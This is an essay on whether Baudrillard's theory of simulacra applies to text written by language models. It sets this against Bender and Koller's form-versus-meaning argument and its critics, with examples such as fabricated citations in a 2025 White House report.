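# Baudrillard and text written by language models: signs, referents and meaning

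## Baudrillard's theory of signs without referents

Jean Baudrillard (1929–2007) was a French sociologist and philosopher who argued that the signs of modern life, from advertisements to television news, no longer refer to anything in the world, only to other signs. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, philosophers and media theorists have applied this idea to the text that chatbots write. They suggest that a program that learned from text alone produces sentences that don't refer to anything in the world.

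The dispute over whether Baudrillard's theory applies to text written by language models involves two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether the words in a single sentence written by a chatbot, such as "the bridge is closed", mean anything and are about a bridge. The second is whether public writing as a whole loses its meaning once machines write a large share of it. Some linguists have reached a conclusion about the first question that sounds much like Baudrillard's, but they argue for it differently, and the two arguments support each other less than it's easy to assume.

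### Signs and language models

The vocabulary comes from the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure (1857–1913). For Saussure, a sign joins a signifier, which is a sound or a written mark, to a signified, which is a concept. The word "horse" is a signifier, and the idea of a horse is its signified. The referent is the thing in the world that the sign stands for, in this case the animal itself. The word "unicorn" has a signified but no referent, and people still understand it, so a sign can have meaning without a referent. Baudrillard and his readers often move from the loss of the referent to the loss of meaning, and that step needs an argument.

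Saussure also held that a sign gets its value from its differences from other signs. French uses *mouton* for both the animal and its meat, while English has "sheep" and "mutton", so "sheep" and *mouton* differ in value even when both name the same animal. Baudrillard first extended this idea from words to consumer goods. Douglas Kellner writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Baudrillard* that the early books added "sign-value" to Marx's account of the commodity, since people buy a sports car partly for the prestige of its rank among other cars. In *Symbolic Exchange and Death* (1976), Baudrillard went much further, announcing the end of "the classical era of the sign" and arguing that simulation had replaced production as the organising principle of society.

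A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers to better predict the next token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) from the tokens before it. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write the result as the conditional probability P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which is the probability of each possible next token given the tokens so far. To produce text, the software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Developers usually then turn the predictor into an assistant through a second stage called post-training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain that the AI company Anthropic has the model answer users in sample dialogues, then reinforces helpful and accurate replies and discourages inaccurate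 or harmful ones. The finished model still writes one token at a time, but both the text it learned to predict and people's judgements of its answers have shaped it.

### The precession of simulacra

Baudrillard set out his mature theory in "The Precession of Simulacra", the essay that opens his 1981 book *Simulacra and Simulation*. "Precession" here means coming first. A simulacrum (plural simulacra) is a copy or sign that has no original, or has lost it. Some AI researchers, including Shanahan and colleagues, use "simulacrum" differently, to mean a character that a language model plays.

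In the English version of the essay, Baudrillard (1988), in *Selected Writings*, starts from a fable by the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges. The mapmakers of an empire draw a map so detailed that it covers the whole territory. As the empire declines, the map frays until only a few shreds remain in the deserts. In the fable, the land exists before the map that copies it, and outlasts it. Baudrillard argues that today the map comes first and "engenders the territory", and that the land is what remains in shreds, rotting across the map. He then says that even this reversed fable is "useless", because it still assumes a difference between map and land, which he thinks has disappeared.

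Baudrillard defines simulation as "the generation by models of a real without origin or ...", and calls the product the hyperreal. By "models" he means codes and templates of every kind, including "matrices, memory banks and command models". He was writing decades before chatbots like ChatGPT existed, and it is a coincidence that the word also appears in "language model".

Baudrillard's best examples of a model coming before a fact are hold-ups and hijackings. Everyone involved already knows how such an event goes, how the media will present it and what is likely to follow, so each new one follows a familiar script. This is a believable claim about how people behave when they have watched a lot of news. He makes a far stronger claim about a bombing in Italy. He lists the rival explanations (left-wing extremists, right-wing provocateurs, centrists out to discredit both, the police) and declares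 them all equally true, adding that the search for proof does nothing to stop the "vertigo of interpretation". This doesn't follow, because somebody planted the bomb even if all four explanations were available before the facts came in.

Hyperreality is the condition in which people take what models generate as reality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the examples of theme parks, shopping malls, televised sport and virtual-reality games, which are more intense than everyday life and whose codes and images come to govern how people think and act. In *Baudrillard's Nihilism and the End of Theory*, the sociologist Anthony King puts the idea in Saussure's terms. In hyperreal culture, the signifier separates from the signified and then erases it, so that television images signify only themselves. On this reading, the sign loses much more than the word "unicorn" does, because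 "unicorn" has no referent but still expresses a concept.

Baudrillard uses an example from medicine to explain why people don't simply see through simulation. Someone who feigns an illness stays in bed and pretends, and a doctor who examines him can find out that he isn't ill. Someone who simulates an illness, in the sense Baudrillard takes from Littré's French dictionary, produces some of the symptoms in himself. The doctor then finds real symptoms, and Baudrillard holds that there is no objective answer to whether the patient is ill. Feigning only hides the difference between true and false, while simulation threatens the difference itself. If people can produce any symptom at will, symptoms are no longer evidence of illness, and medicine, which treats illnesses through their causes, has no basis for treatment. Baudrillard quotes a psychiatric opinion from 1865 that every mental illness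 has its own order of symptoms, which an impostor won't know, and dismisses it as an attempt to save the idea of truth by any means. He says that armies used to unmask and punish malingerers, but now discharge a good enough one as though he were really mad.

The example works better for some illnesses than for others. A man who gives himself a fever by some trick has a real fever but no infection, and a laboratory can often show this. Madness suits Baudrillard better, because behaviour may be nearly everything a doctor has to judge by, and a person who acts mad thoroughly and long enough may leave no further fact to discover. How well the argument applies to a new case therefore depends a good deal on whether there is something besides the symptoms and whether anyone can check it.

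### The four phases of the image

Baudrillard describes four successive phases of the image, a word he uses loosely for signs in general. Everyday examples of the first three are easy to find, but the fourth is harder to illustrate.

1. The image reflects a basic reality. A passport photograph does this.
2. It masks and perverts a basic reality. A hotel brochure shows the beach and crops out the motorway behind it.
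3. It masks the absence of a basic reality. A supermarket sells chicken under the name of a farm that never existed.
4. It bears no relation to any reality whatever and is "its own pure simulacrum". Blue-raspberry sweets come close: people judge the flavour by other blue sweets, and hardly anyone compares it with a fruit.

(The 1994 English translation of the book has "profound reality" where the 1988 selection has "basic reality".)

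The decisive change, for Baudrillard, comes between the brochure and the farm label. The brochure hides something that a guest can find by walking round to the back of the hotel, whereas the label hides the fact that there is nothing to find. Critics of ideology, Marxists above all, treat every misleading image like the brochure, because they assume that a good analysis can recover the truth underneath. Baudrillard thinks they are out of date, and his main example is Disneyland. He agrees with them that the park offers a flattering miniature of American values, but adds that its open make-believe serves to convince people that the America outside it is real, when Los Angeles and the country around it are already just as hyperreal.

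### Why simulation is more than false representation

The later comparison with language models depends on Baudrillard's further claim that representation rests on a wager. The wager is that people can exchange a sign for its meaning and that something guarantees the exchange. For most of Western history, the guarantor was God.

Money offers a rough parallel. While a government promises gold for its banknotes, a forged note is a false claim on real gold, and catching forgers protects the system. Now suppose the gold has gone and notes exchange only for other notes. Catching forgers no longer restores anything, because the genuine notes have no gold behind them either. Baudrillard thinks signs are in this position. A defender of representation wants to treat simulation as one more forgery, a false picture that a true picture could correct. Baudrillard replies that "simulation envelops the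 whole edifice of representation as itself a simulacrum". The accurate pictures are in the same trouble as the inaccurate ones. (Notes without gold do still buy bread, though, so a sign might lose its guarantor and keep its use. Baudrillard doesn't dwell on this.)

Baudrillard's historical example is the dispute over icons in Byzantium. He thinks the iconoclasts understood religious images better than the worshippers did, though people usually suppose that they smashed the images because they thought little of them. In his account, the iconoclasts could have tolerated icons if they had believed that icons merely distorted God, but they feared that the icons concealed nothing and that there had never been a God behind them.

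The modern case is less convincing. In a passage of *Simulacra and Simulation* missing from the 1988 selection, Baudrillard discusses the painted caves at Lascaux. The authorities closed them to visitors to preserve them and built an exact replica five hundred metres away. He concludes that the duplicate makes both caves artificial. But the authorities had a reason to close the original only because no replica could make up for damage to it. The replica changed how visitors see the paintings but did not remove the difference between the two caves.

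Baudrillard's claim implies that even a chatbot's true sentences are simulacra, and that checking them misses the point. He calls the wish to restore the truth beneath the simulacrum "a false problem". His claim goes well beyond the usual complaint that chatbots make things up. A chatbot that invents a court case has produced a false representation, which a clerk can correct using the court records.

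### Objections, and the defence of provocation

Even sympathetic readers think Baudrillard overstates his case. Kellner values his work on simulation from the 1970s and early 1980s, but calls him a "hardly trustworthy" guide to the era he announced. Kellner thinks Baudrillard exaggerates the break with modern society and falls into technological determinism, writing as if media technology and signs developed by themselves and changed society, with economics and politics playing no part.

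Baudrillard had a poor record of prediction. In an essay published in 1989, he treated the Berlin Wall as the emblem of a frozen history in which nothing more could happen, and the Wall came down shortly afterwards. A few days before fighting began in the Gulf in 1991, he published "The Gulf War Will Not Take Place". He followed it with an essay denying that the war was really taking place, and another maintaining that it had not taken place, because it was a media spectacle and not a genuine war. Kellner grants that this captures something about how people watched the war, but objects that it erases everything specific about the war itself. Baudrillard's response to his failed predictions is more troubling than the failures, because he reclassified the upheavals of 1989–1991 as "weak events" and went on maintaining that history had ended. It is hard to think of any event that would have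 counted as evidence against that claim.

King objects that Baudrillard makes claims about television without investigating how people make and watch it. Had he done so, he would have found viewers interpreting what they see, arguing about it with one another and using it to make sense of their own lives. He would also have found programme-makers working from the shared understandings of a particular society. The images may mislead, but they are still tied to the people who make and use them.

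One of Baudrillard's own thought experiments supports the same point. He suggests staging a fake hold-up with harmless weapons and a trustworthy hostage. He predicts that it won't stay fake, because a police officer will really shoot or a customer will die of a heart attack. He concludes that nobody can isolate a simulation from the real, and then that nobody can isolate the real either. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second is hard to reconcile with his own example, in which the customer really dies.

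Baudrillard's defenders usually reply that he never meant to be checked in this way. King quotes him as writing that "theoretical violence, not truth, is the only resource left us". On this view, if culture no longer refers to anything outside itself, theory can't stand back and describe it, and should become "an event in and of itself" that jolts the reader. The sociologist Bryan Turner similarly defends the fragmentary style as an imitation of the disorder it deals with. Baudrillard called his method "theory fiction", and Kellner suggests reading the later books as science fiction that exaggerates present trends as a warning. An article from the Evatt Foundation credits the sociologist Mike Gane's 1991 defence of Baudrillard with challenging errors in Kellner's own reading.

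King isn't persuaded by the defence. He argues that a novel such as J. G. Ballard's *Crash* puts the reader inside a debased culture, while Baudrillard stands outside it and makes general statements, as academics do, but with less support. Kellner likewise says that Baudrillard wants to reveal what is really happening, but also to be able to say he was only joking. The defence has some force, because exaggeration can make people notice things they had stopped seeing. But if Baudrillard's statements are provocations that the fall of the Berlin Wall can't refute, nobody can cite them as evidence that a chatbot's sentences are empty.

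## The argument that language models learn form without meaning

Unlike Baudrillard, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) assume that people's words connect to the world. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), they argue that a program trained only on text never gets that connection, and so can't learn what the text means.

### The definitions and the premises

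Bender and Koller use "form" for anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, bytes or movements of the mouth. People produce forms in order to inform someone, ask for something or just be sociable. Bender and Koller call what the speaker wants to get across the communicative intent. It is always about something outside language, though that can be abstract (a bank account) or imaginary. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and intents:

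M ⊆ E × I

M is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that people can use e to evoke. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e.

Speakers do this using conventional meaning, the part of an expression's meaning that stays the same in every use. This is another relation, C ⊆ E × S, which pairs each expression with a standing meaning s. Bender and Koller require that s have some interpretation, such as a way of testing whether a sentence is true. In their example, someone says that a photographer "asked me to do a Napoleon". In English, "Napoleon" conventionally refers to the emperor, and the listener works out from the situation that the speaker means a pose with one hand inside the coat. In Saussure's terms, E contains the signifiers and S roughly the signifieds, while the intent belongs to the speaker, not the language.

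The argument goes like this:

1. Learning meaning requires learning M, or at least C.
2. Both relations connect expressions to something outside language.
3. A language model, which Bender and Koller define as any system trained only to predict strings, sees nothing in training but expressions.
4. Expressions alone don't carry enough signal to recover what they go with.
5. So a language model can't learn meaning.

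In this argument, learning meaning from form alone is like trying to fill in the right-hand column of a two-column table when you have only the left, and more rows wouldn't help. Bender and Koller add evidence that children don't seem to learn language from form alone. Dutch-speaking children who choose to watch German television don't pick up German from it, and toddlers learn the name of a thing when they and an adult are both attending to it.

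### The octopus and the Java code

In their best-known illustration, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English but is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time he can predict B's replies with great accuracy. Then he gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A himself.

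O can probably pass as B while A sends small talk. Chat about the day is mostly social and only has to be coherent, so a good grasp of form is enough.

Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks what B thinks. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, and couldn't pick a coconut out of a row of objects. But he has noticed that B used to answer similarly worded messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so he sends that. A may well be satisfied. Bender and Koller argue that A alone gives the reply its meaning, by assuming that somebody meant something by it.

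Finally, a bear chases A, who has grabbed some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. A reply now has to connect words with real objects and contain a new idea. Bender and Koller think O would fail here if A survived long enough to notice.

Readers have often taken these scenes as a test of actual models. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the dispute, calls the scenes illustrative rather than diagnostic, and quotes Bender as saying she wanted to show what is missing from the octopus's input.

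The Java example removes the complications of human conversation. Bender and Koller take the meaning of a program to be just the function from its inputs to its outputs. Suppose that developers train a language model on all the well-formed Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub, without a compiler or any examples of what a program does, then ask it to run a program. In a companion example, the model is trained on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs, and has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller call these tests "ridiculous" and use them to show that nothing in the training data would prepare a model for such tasks.

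Bender and Koller also report the objection that code on GitHub includes unit tests, which are short pieces of code that state what a program should output for a given input. They accept that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. English text contains similar material, such as exam questions printed with their answers and repair manuals that describe what happens when you loosen a screw. It isn't obvious that a model needs special equipment to learn from this material, and an argument from definitions can't settle whether it does.

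### Coherence in the eye of the beholder

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), the source of the phrase "stochastic parrot", extends the catapult scene into a general account of reading. It discusses a passage by GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, that gives a detailed life of the leader of the Russian mercenary company Wagner. The paper calls the passage "seemingly coherent" because coherence is "in the eye of the beholder". People make sense of language by working out what the other person believes and intends. They do this even with an author they have never met, by building a rough picture of who the author is and what knowledge they share. Readers can't easily stop doing this, so they also do it with text that has no such author. On this account, the model is "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" by probability, without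 reference to meaning.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" gives an example of how fluent machine output can hurt someone. A Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Translation software turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. The translation was fluent, and the police assumed it was what he had meant.

Bender stands by the phrase. In a May 2026 post, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, she writes that she has been watching its use on social media since the paper came out, at first because she was interested, as a linguist, in how a new phrase develops. Her claim has also changed little. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, quotes Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna as writing that models "only manipulate the form of language, with neither understanding nor communicative intent". Researchers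 have never agreed on this. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of language-processing researchers thought that text alone could give a model some real understanding of language.

### Does meaning have to be somebody's intent?

The literary scholar Ted Underwood, in *Mapping the Latent Spaces of Culture*, rejects the argument's starting definition of meaning. He grants that models don't represent goals of their own, but argues that historians regularly find meaning in nursery rhymes, genres and ruins, which never had a single author with a clear purpose. If historians could find meaning only in intentional communication, they wouldn't find much in the past. In his example, users of early image generators discovered that adding "Unreal Engine" to a request produced glossy, cartoonish pictures, because so many captions on video game screenshots name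 the software that made them. The phrase had acquired a use that no one had decided on and that isn't in any dictionary.

Underwood is right that "meaning" covers more than intent, and his argument explains why we can learn something about a culture from a model's output. It explains less about a sentence like "the bridge is closed", which people use to decide whether to take another road. A ruin can mean a great deal to a historian without giving anyone that kind of information.

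Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that the octopus test treats reference as the key to meaning. People understand "justice", which has no obvious referent, and "aphid-sized accordion", which has none at all. The meaning of "postage stamp" doesn't depend on the stamps anyone has seen, since a country could make stamps of clear glass and intelligent ants might use pheromones. Something is a stamp, roughly, if you pay for it and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts, and text contains plenty of evidence about those relations.

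This objection only partly applies to Bender and Koller, who define meaning by intent and allow for intents about imaginary things. But they repeatedly use coconuts, which are physical objects, to explain what O lacks. The theory also resembles Saussure's view that a sign gets its value from its place among other signs. Baudrillard took signs that refer only to other signs as a symptom of collapse, whereas Piantadosi and Hill think much of meaning normally works in a similar way. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes, for the same reason, that a text-only model's representations lack meaning if meaning is reference alone, but not if it includes what the logician Gottlob Frege called sense, the way an expression presents its object.

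### How much of the world gets into text

Bender and Koller's argument depends most on the premise that expressions alone carry too little signal. The table with the missing column leaves out that people choose and order their words to fit what they mean, so the left-hand column contains traces of the right. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) distinguishes human writing from random signs with no connection to anyone's use of them. Training on such random signs would yield no meaning. Piantadosi and Hill compare the learner to an astronomer, who can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement because gravity produced the movement.

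There is evidence that models recover some of this structure. Piantadosi and Hill cite work in which a model trained only on text reproduced key parts of the geometry of colour, meaning which colours lie near which, and other work in which a few grounded examples were enough to align a model's structure with the real one. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) answers the octopus test with evidence that researchers can map word representations from language models onto those of vision models and use them to retrieve the right visual concept. A text-only model may still need someone to point at a red thing and say "red", but it seems to need only a few such examples.

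The philosopher Christoph Durt and his co-authors, Froese and Fuchs, take a middle position in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*. They agree with Bender and Koller that models don't understand, and that words get their meaning from use in the world. But they deny that this leaves text without meaning, because a body of text reflects such use in a limited and distorted way. They compare a language to a glove that moving hands have shaped over time. A model moves the glove electronically with no hand inside, and the gestures still make sense to people because people's hands formed them. When GPT-3 answered a survey question about strange experiences during the pandemic, it wrote of growing anxiety and intrusive thoughts about the virus. It had no such experiences, but many people had, and had described them in similar words.

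Bender and Koller concede more than their slogan suggests, writing that models learn "some reflection of meaning" that is useful but incomplete. Their disagreement with Durt and colleagues is therefore largely about how much meaning models learn, and whether readers find meaning in the output or supply it themselves. The philosopher Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, goes further and denies that form and meaning are cleanly separate, arguing that even a mechanical rule-follower has to identify a symbol as that symbol. That argument seems too easy, because a coin-sorting machine can tell two coins apart without knowing what money is.

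### Words that refer through a community

Even if a model learns little about coconuts, its word "coconut" might still refer to them. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, begin with two cases. In the first, ants wandering through the sand at a picnic happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the second, Luke, a logic student who has read one mistaken line about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, texts you the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, while Luke has said something false about Peano (Kurt Gödel proved it), even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is wrong. Luke's word refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to the man. Similarly, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm".

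A model's training text has this history too, so its words may refer to Peano or to apples even though it has never met Peano or tasted an apple. Mandelkern and Linzen think this depends on whether the model counts as a member of the community, which they leave open. They also note that they are asking whether the link between word and thing exists, while Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn it. The octopus could therefore refer to coconuts without being able to find one.

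Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that community use isn't enough. English has two words spelled "bat", and deferring to English speakers doesn't settle which one appears in "A bat is stuck in the window". Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat in the window, mistakes it for the animal and says the sentence. Everyone else can see the cricket bat and takes her to mean that, yet most people would judge that she said something false. They argue that her intention determined what she said and that a model has no such intentions, so its sentences have no literal meaning, although readers can still learn true things from them.

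The claim about models is the weak point of the argument. If a chatbot writes that sentence in a story about a cricket match, it will probably go on to mention the batsman and not the wings, so something in its computation has selected one reading. Piantadosi and Hill would count this as a kind of intent, because an internal state that represents one meaning causes the words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have the attitudes that intent requires. Mandelkern and Linzen warn against requiring more of a model than of a small child, who can refer to things without a clear idea of a speech community. The two sides have no agreed test for intention.

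### What the 2020 paper predicted

Bender and Koller also made predictions, which have held up less well than their definitions. They tried the bear example on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and it suggested punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It gave seven, six, ten and five, and once a line of dialogue with no number in it. They concluded that the sum was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

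This was a poor test even then. GPT-2 was trained to continue web pages, and a web page that opens with a sum need not go on to give the answer. The prediction about arithmetic proved wrong almost at once. *To Dissect an Octopus* reports that GPT-3, which appeared the same year as the prediction and was also trained only to predict text, got arithmetic questions right when the blogger Gwern Branwen tried them. With some coaxing, it also gave reasonable advice about the bear. Models now write mathematical proofs that a computer program can check step by step.

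Such results are hard to explain by a reader's generosity. When A reads "Cool idea, great job!", she can supply the meaning herself, but she can't build a working catapult from bad instructions by reading them generously, and a proof-checking program only applies fixed rules. Bender could answer that a proof checker also works on form, so learning from form alone should succeed most in mathematics. But in 2020 she and Koller offered arithmetic as a case where language has to connect to a world outside itself.

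None of this refutes the conceptual claim, which is only that a form-only system "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". Lupyan says models have passed the Turing test, but a defender can reply that this test, or any other a model passes, wasn't sensitive enough. Bender and Koller argue similarly about translation. They admit that if programs trained on separate French and English texts, with no paired sentences, came to translate as well as ordinary systems, this would seem to contradict them. But they suggest that it might only show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. A claim protected from counterevidence in this way is really a definition, and it can't be used to predict what models will be able to do.

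### Models that train on more than form

Current models aren't language models in Bender and Koller's sense, because developers have supplied much of what the thought experiments left out. Models train on pictures paired with words, which is what the question about jumping dogs required. Developers also run the programs that models write and reward the ones that work, which supplies the inputs and outputs missing from the Java example. They also give models problems with known answers and reward correct solutions.

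Feedback from people can also ground a model's words in meaning, though less obviously. When a rater judges which of two replies better serves a person's request, the judgement depends on what the person wanted and not only on which words usually follow which. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, describe this as a signal about communicative success that raw text lacks. Bender and Koller themselves listed dialogues marked for success among the data from which a system might learn meaning. The grounding is thin, though, because a rater often judges a reply just by reading it, so a wrong reply that sounds right can earn the same reward as a correct one. Running a program is a stricter check, but it only covers matters that a computer can decide.

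The 2020 argument no longer applies to the chatbots people use, though it may hold for a pure text predictor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument holds up better, because they think a model could train on every photograph in the world and still have no intentions.

Cheng and Cotterell have meanwhile rescued part of the original idea in a more exact form. Let M now stand for the meaning a speaker intends, U for the utterance and C for the context, including the earlier conversation. The uncertainty that remains about the meaning after hearing only the utterance has two parts:

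H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

H(M | U, C) is the ambiguity that remains even in context, which is usually small. I(M; C | U) is what only the context can clear up. Cheng and Cotterell prove that if p is the probability of recovering the intended meaning from the utterance alone, then

p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log(|M| − 1)

where |M| is the number of possible meanings and H₂(p) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability p. Mandarin speakers, for instance, often leave out pronouns. If a sentence could be about any of four people, all equally likely, then H(M | U) is 2 bits and the formula gives a ceiling of one in four. No training of any kind can raise it.

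But the limit applies just as much to a person who finds the sentence on a scrap of paper. A chatbot can also read the conversation so far, and a user can send it a photograph. The limit depends on what a listener has to go on at the time, and training can't make up for what is missing. A model trained on a million pictures of bridges hasn't seen this one. If it writes that the bridge is closed, a driver would want to know who is accountable if the sentence is wrong. Bender and colleagues warned in 2021 that synthetic text can enter a conversation without anyone being accountable for it, and better training data doesn't make anyone accountable.

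## Readings of model-written text as simulacra

Bender and Koller think that a pure text predictor lacks something people have, and writers who apply Baudrillard to chatbots often seem to agree. But several of these writers start from his work on thinking machines, where he had almost the opposite worry, that such machines would leave the world with too much reality.

### Baudrillard on thinking machines

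In his later work, Baudrillard used the phrase "perfect crime" for the elimination of the real world through complete knowledge. People build machines to record, calculate and explain everything, until nothing can surprise them. Caruso (2025), in *L'intelligenza artificiale ne Il patto di lucidità o l'intelligenza del male*, quotes Baudrillard's description of the goal as "an entirely positive world", free of illusion, evil and even death. The physical world remains, but the crime eliminates what Baudrillard called the principle of reality, roughly the idea that something exists apart from our account of it.

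In 1999, Baudrillard called AI "the final solution to thinking". Caruso explains that in *The Intelligence of Evil* (2004), he treated AI as the easy way out for people who can't accept a world they don't control, and called it stupid because it is meant to be free of all stupidity. In the June 2026 issue of the journal Baudrillard Now, the sociologist Nello Barile quotes his quip that AI "lacks artifice and therefore intelligence".

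Two more of his phrases now turn up in discussions of chatbots. "The automatic writing of the world" comes from the subtitle of his article *The Virtual Illusion* (1995). He meant that digital technology in general turns the world itself into data, though the phrase sounds like a forecast of ChatGPT. He also believed that intelligent machines offer people "the spectacle of thought" instead of thought itself.

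Baudrillard's idea of the perfect crime fits chatbots less well than its wording suggests. It requires a machine that verifies everything, whereas chatbots are usually criticized for writing things nobody has verified.

### The perfect crime and the stone soup

François Debrix, a political theorist who has translated Baudrillard, nevertheless applies the idea directly in "AI's Perfect Crime", an essay in an earlier issue of Baudrillard Now. He argues that people wanted their own reason to explain the world fully, and built machines to complete the explanation. He therefore interprets warnings about human extinction as a kind of mourning for a human subject that people had planned all along to replace.

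Debrix's main opponent is the philosopher Byung-Chul Han, who holds that AI only computes, while people can think because the world grips them before they reflect on it. Debrix replies that ChatGPT does more than process fixed facts, since it can compose a new poem or adjust a research paper to its readers. He says that probably nobody can tell whether the passion in such work is real or simulated, and that the same is true of many human beings. He relies heavily here on the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's opinion that these systems understand. Debrix disputes the distinction between human thought and machine output that Bender's argument depends on, and does not argue that chatbots produce empty text.

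Ed Krayewski, a journalist, rejects Debrix's conclusion in the June 2026 issue of Baudrillard Now. He argues that a chatbot can't exterminate the real world by verifying it, because it bypasses the real world entirely. It recombines pieces of human writing, so its output refers only to other text. He calls generative AI native to "the fourth order", which these writers use more or less interchangeably with Baudrillard's fourth phase, the sign with no relation to any reality. Debrix and Krayewski start from the same late books but disagree about whether AI can do away with the real world.

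Krayewski compares generative AI to the folk tale of stone soup. A traveller puts a stone in a pot of water and persuades the villagers to add whatever scraps they have. The soup turns out well, though the stone adds nothing to it. If later generations forget this and boil the stone alone, they will starve. The story illustrates well how a model depends on the people who wrote its training text, but it works against his main claim. The villagers' scraps are real food, so the soup is real soup. Likewise, a model that depends on human writing hasn't bypassed the world, because the writers lived in it.

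He also says that a model can rearrange its inputs but never output more than their sum. This shows little, because a mathematical proof is in a sense a rearrangement of its axioms, and mathematicians still learn from proofs, including the ones that models now write.

### Automated users and fake faces

Quelhas Freire (2024), in the conference abstract *Simulating Subjectivity*, is concerned more with who profits from sentences than with what they mean. Baudrillard thought that modern systems of communication need people mainly to respond and take part, and so confirm that the system works. Quelhas Freire calls this role the "subject function" and argues that conversational models automate it. A social media company once needed users to supply its conversation for free, and a model can now generate some of it. The models still depend on the recorded talk of real people, such as the posts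 that Reddit sells as training data, and Quelhas Freire calls this store the "digital common". The proposal explains something about the business of chatbots, and it would hold even if everything they wrote were meaningful.

Barile's own essay is about deepfakes, the AI-generated images and videos that often show real people doing things they never did. He thinks they make Baudrillard's idea of self-referential images easy to observe, and quotes the media scholar Graham Meikle's description of them as "copies without an original". But many of his examples have originals. A pornographic deepfake of the actor Emma Watson harms her because viewers recognise her, and the video of a rebuilt Gaza that Barile discusses depends on viewers knowing who Donald Trump is.

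The journal's editor, Oleg Maltsev, describes AI in the same issue as a factory of simulacra, which produces plausibility where people used to look for information. He concludes that AI makes reality more valuable, because readers will want archives, field notes and authors with first-hand experience. He may be right, but Baudrillard thought attempts to rescue reality in this way were hopeless.

### Ten stories about a Polish professor

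The most developed reading is the journal article *Beyond Fiction* (Lutostański, 2026). In December 2024, Lutostański asked Anthropic's model Claude for ten stories about a Polish university teacher, each under 100 words. He tests them against a theory by the literary scholars Henrik Skov Nielsen, James Phelan and Richard Walsh, who treat fiction as something one person does for another. The writer imagines something that isn't the case and signals that they are doing so, and the reader takes the signal as intended. Lutostański argues that Claude imagines nothing and intends no signal, so its stories simulate fiction without being fiction. He places them in Baudrillard's fourth phase.

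Lutostański closely analyses one story, set in 1981, in which the mathematics professor Jan Kowalski has to choose between keeping his post and joining his students in the protests of Solidarity, the Polish trade union movement. Kowalski realises that some equations "couldn't be solved on a chalkboard". Lutostański points out that "Jan Kowalski" is the Polish "John Smith", a name used on sample forms, and that the last line is a cliché. He calls both the name and the word "Solidarity" floating signifiers, chosen by probability to match the prompt, and says the story bears no relation to any reality.

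The criticism of the style is fair, but it doesn't support the conclusion, because plenty of human writers use stock names and tidy endings. Lutostański himself attributes the mention of Solidarity to the movement's fame, so the word is there because of what happened in Poland. A reader who had never heard of Solidarity would learn from the story that people risked something for it in 1981, which is true.

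He is also inconsistent about which phase the stories belong to. He writes that they "mask the absence of fiction itself", which fits Baudrillard's third phase, but elsewhere he says that they neither point to the real nor conceal its absence, which fits the fourth. The difference matters because readers can still expose what a third-phase story masks, while a fourth-phase story masks nothing.

### One footnote in four phases

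A footnote is easier to classify than a story because it has an obvious referent, the work it names. In May 2025, the White House published a "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health with hundreds of footnotes. The news outlet NOTUS found that several of the cited papers didn't exist. *The Washington Post* then found that some references contained traces that OpenAI's software leaves behind. The White House blamed formatting problems and corrected the report.

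Many of the footnotes named real studies and described them properly, which is the first phase. The second phase is a citation that distorts a real study. The report cited a study of screens and sleep as evidence about children, but Mariana Figueiro, who co-wrote the study, told NOTUS that the participants were college students. The third phase is an invented citation that looks just like the real ones and so hides the absence of a paper. Another footnote credited the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes with a paper on anxiety in teenagers that she had never written.

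An invented paper comes closest to Baudrillard's fourth phase, in which signs refer only to other signs, once other texts start citing it. Late in 2025, the education researcher Ben Williamson reported finding a paper under his name that he hadn't written and that dozens of publications already cited. It isn't clear that a chatbot invented it, since this can happen without one. A made-up article that the publisher Elsevier used as a sample reference in its instructions to authors had gathered hundreds of citations by 2017. But chatbots make it easier to invent papers, and each new citation makes an invented paper look more real to the next author.

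Even here, the difference between real and false remains. Williamson knew that he hadn't written the paper, and anyone else could have looked for it and failed to find it. The dozens of citations are still a serious problem, because they made checking seem unnecessary.

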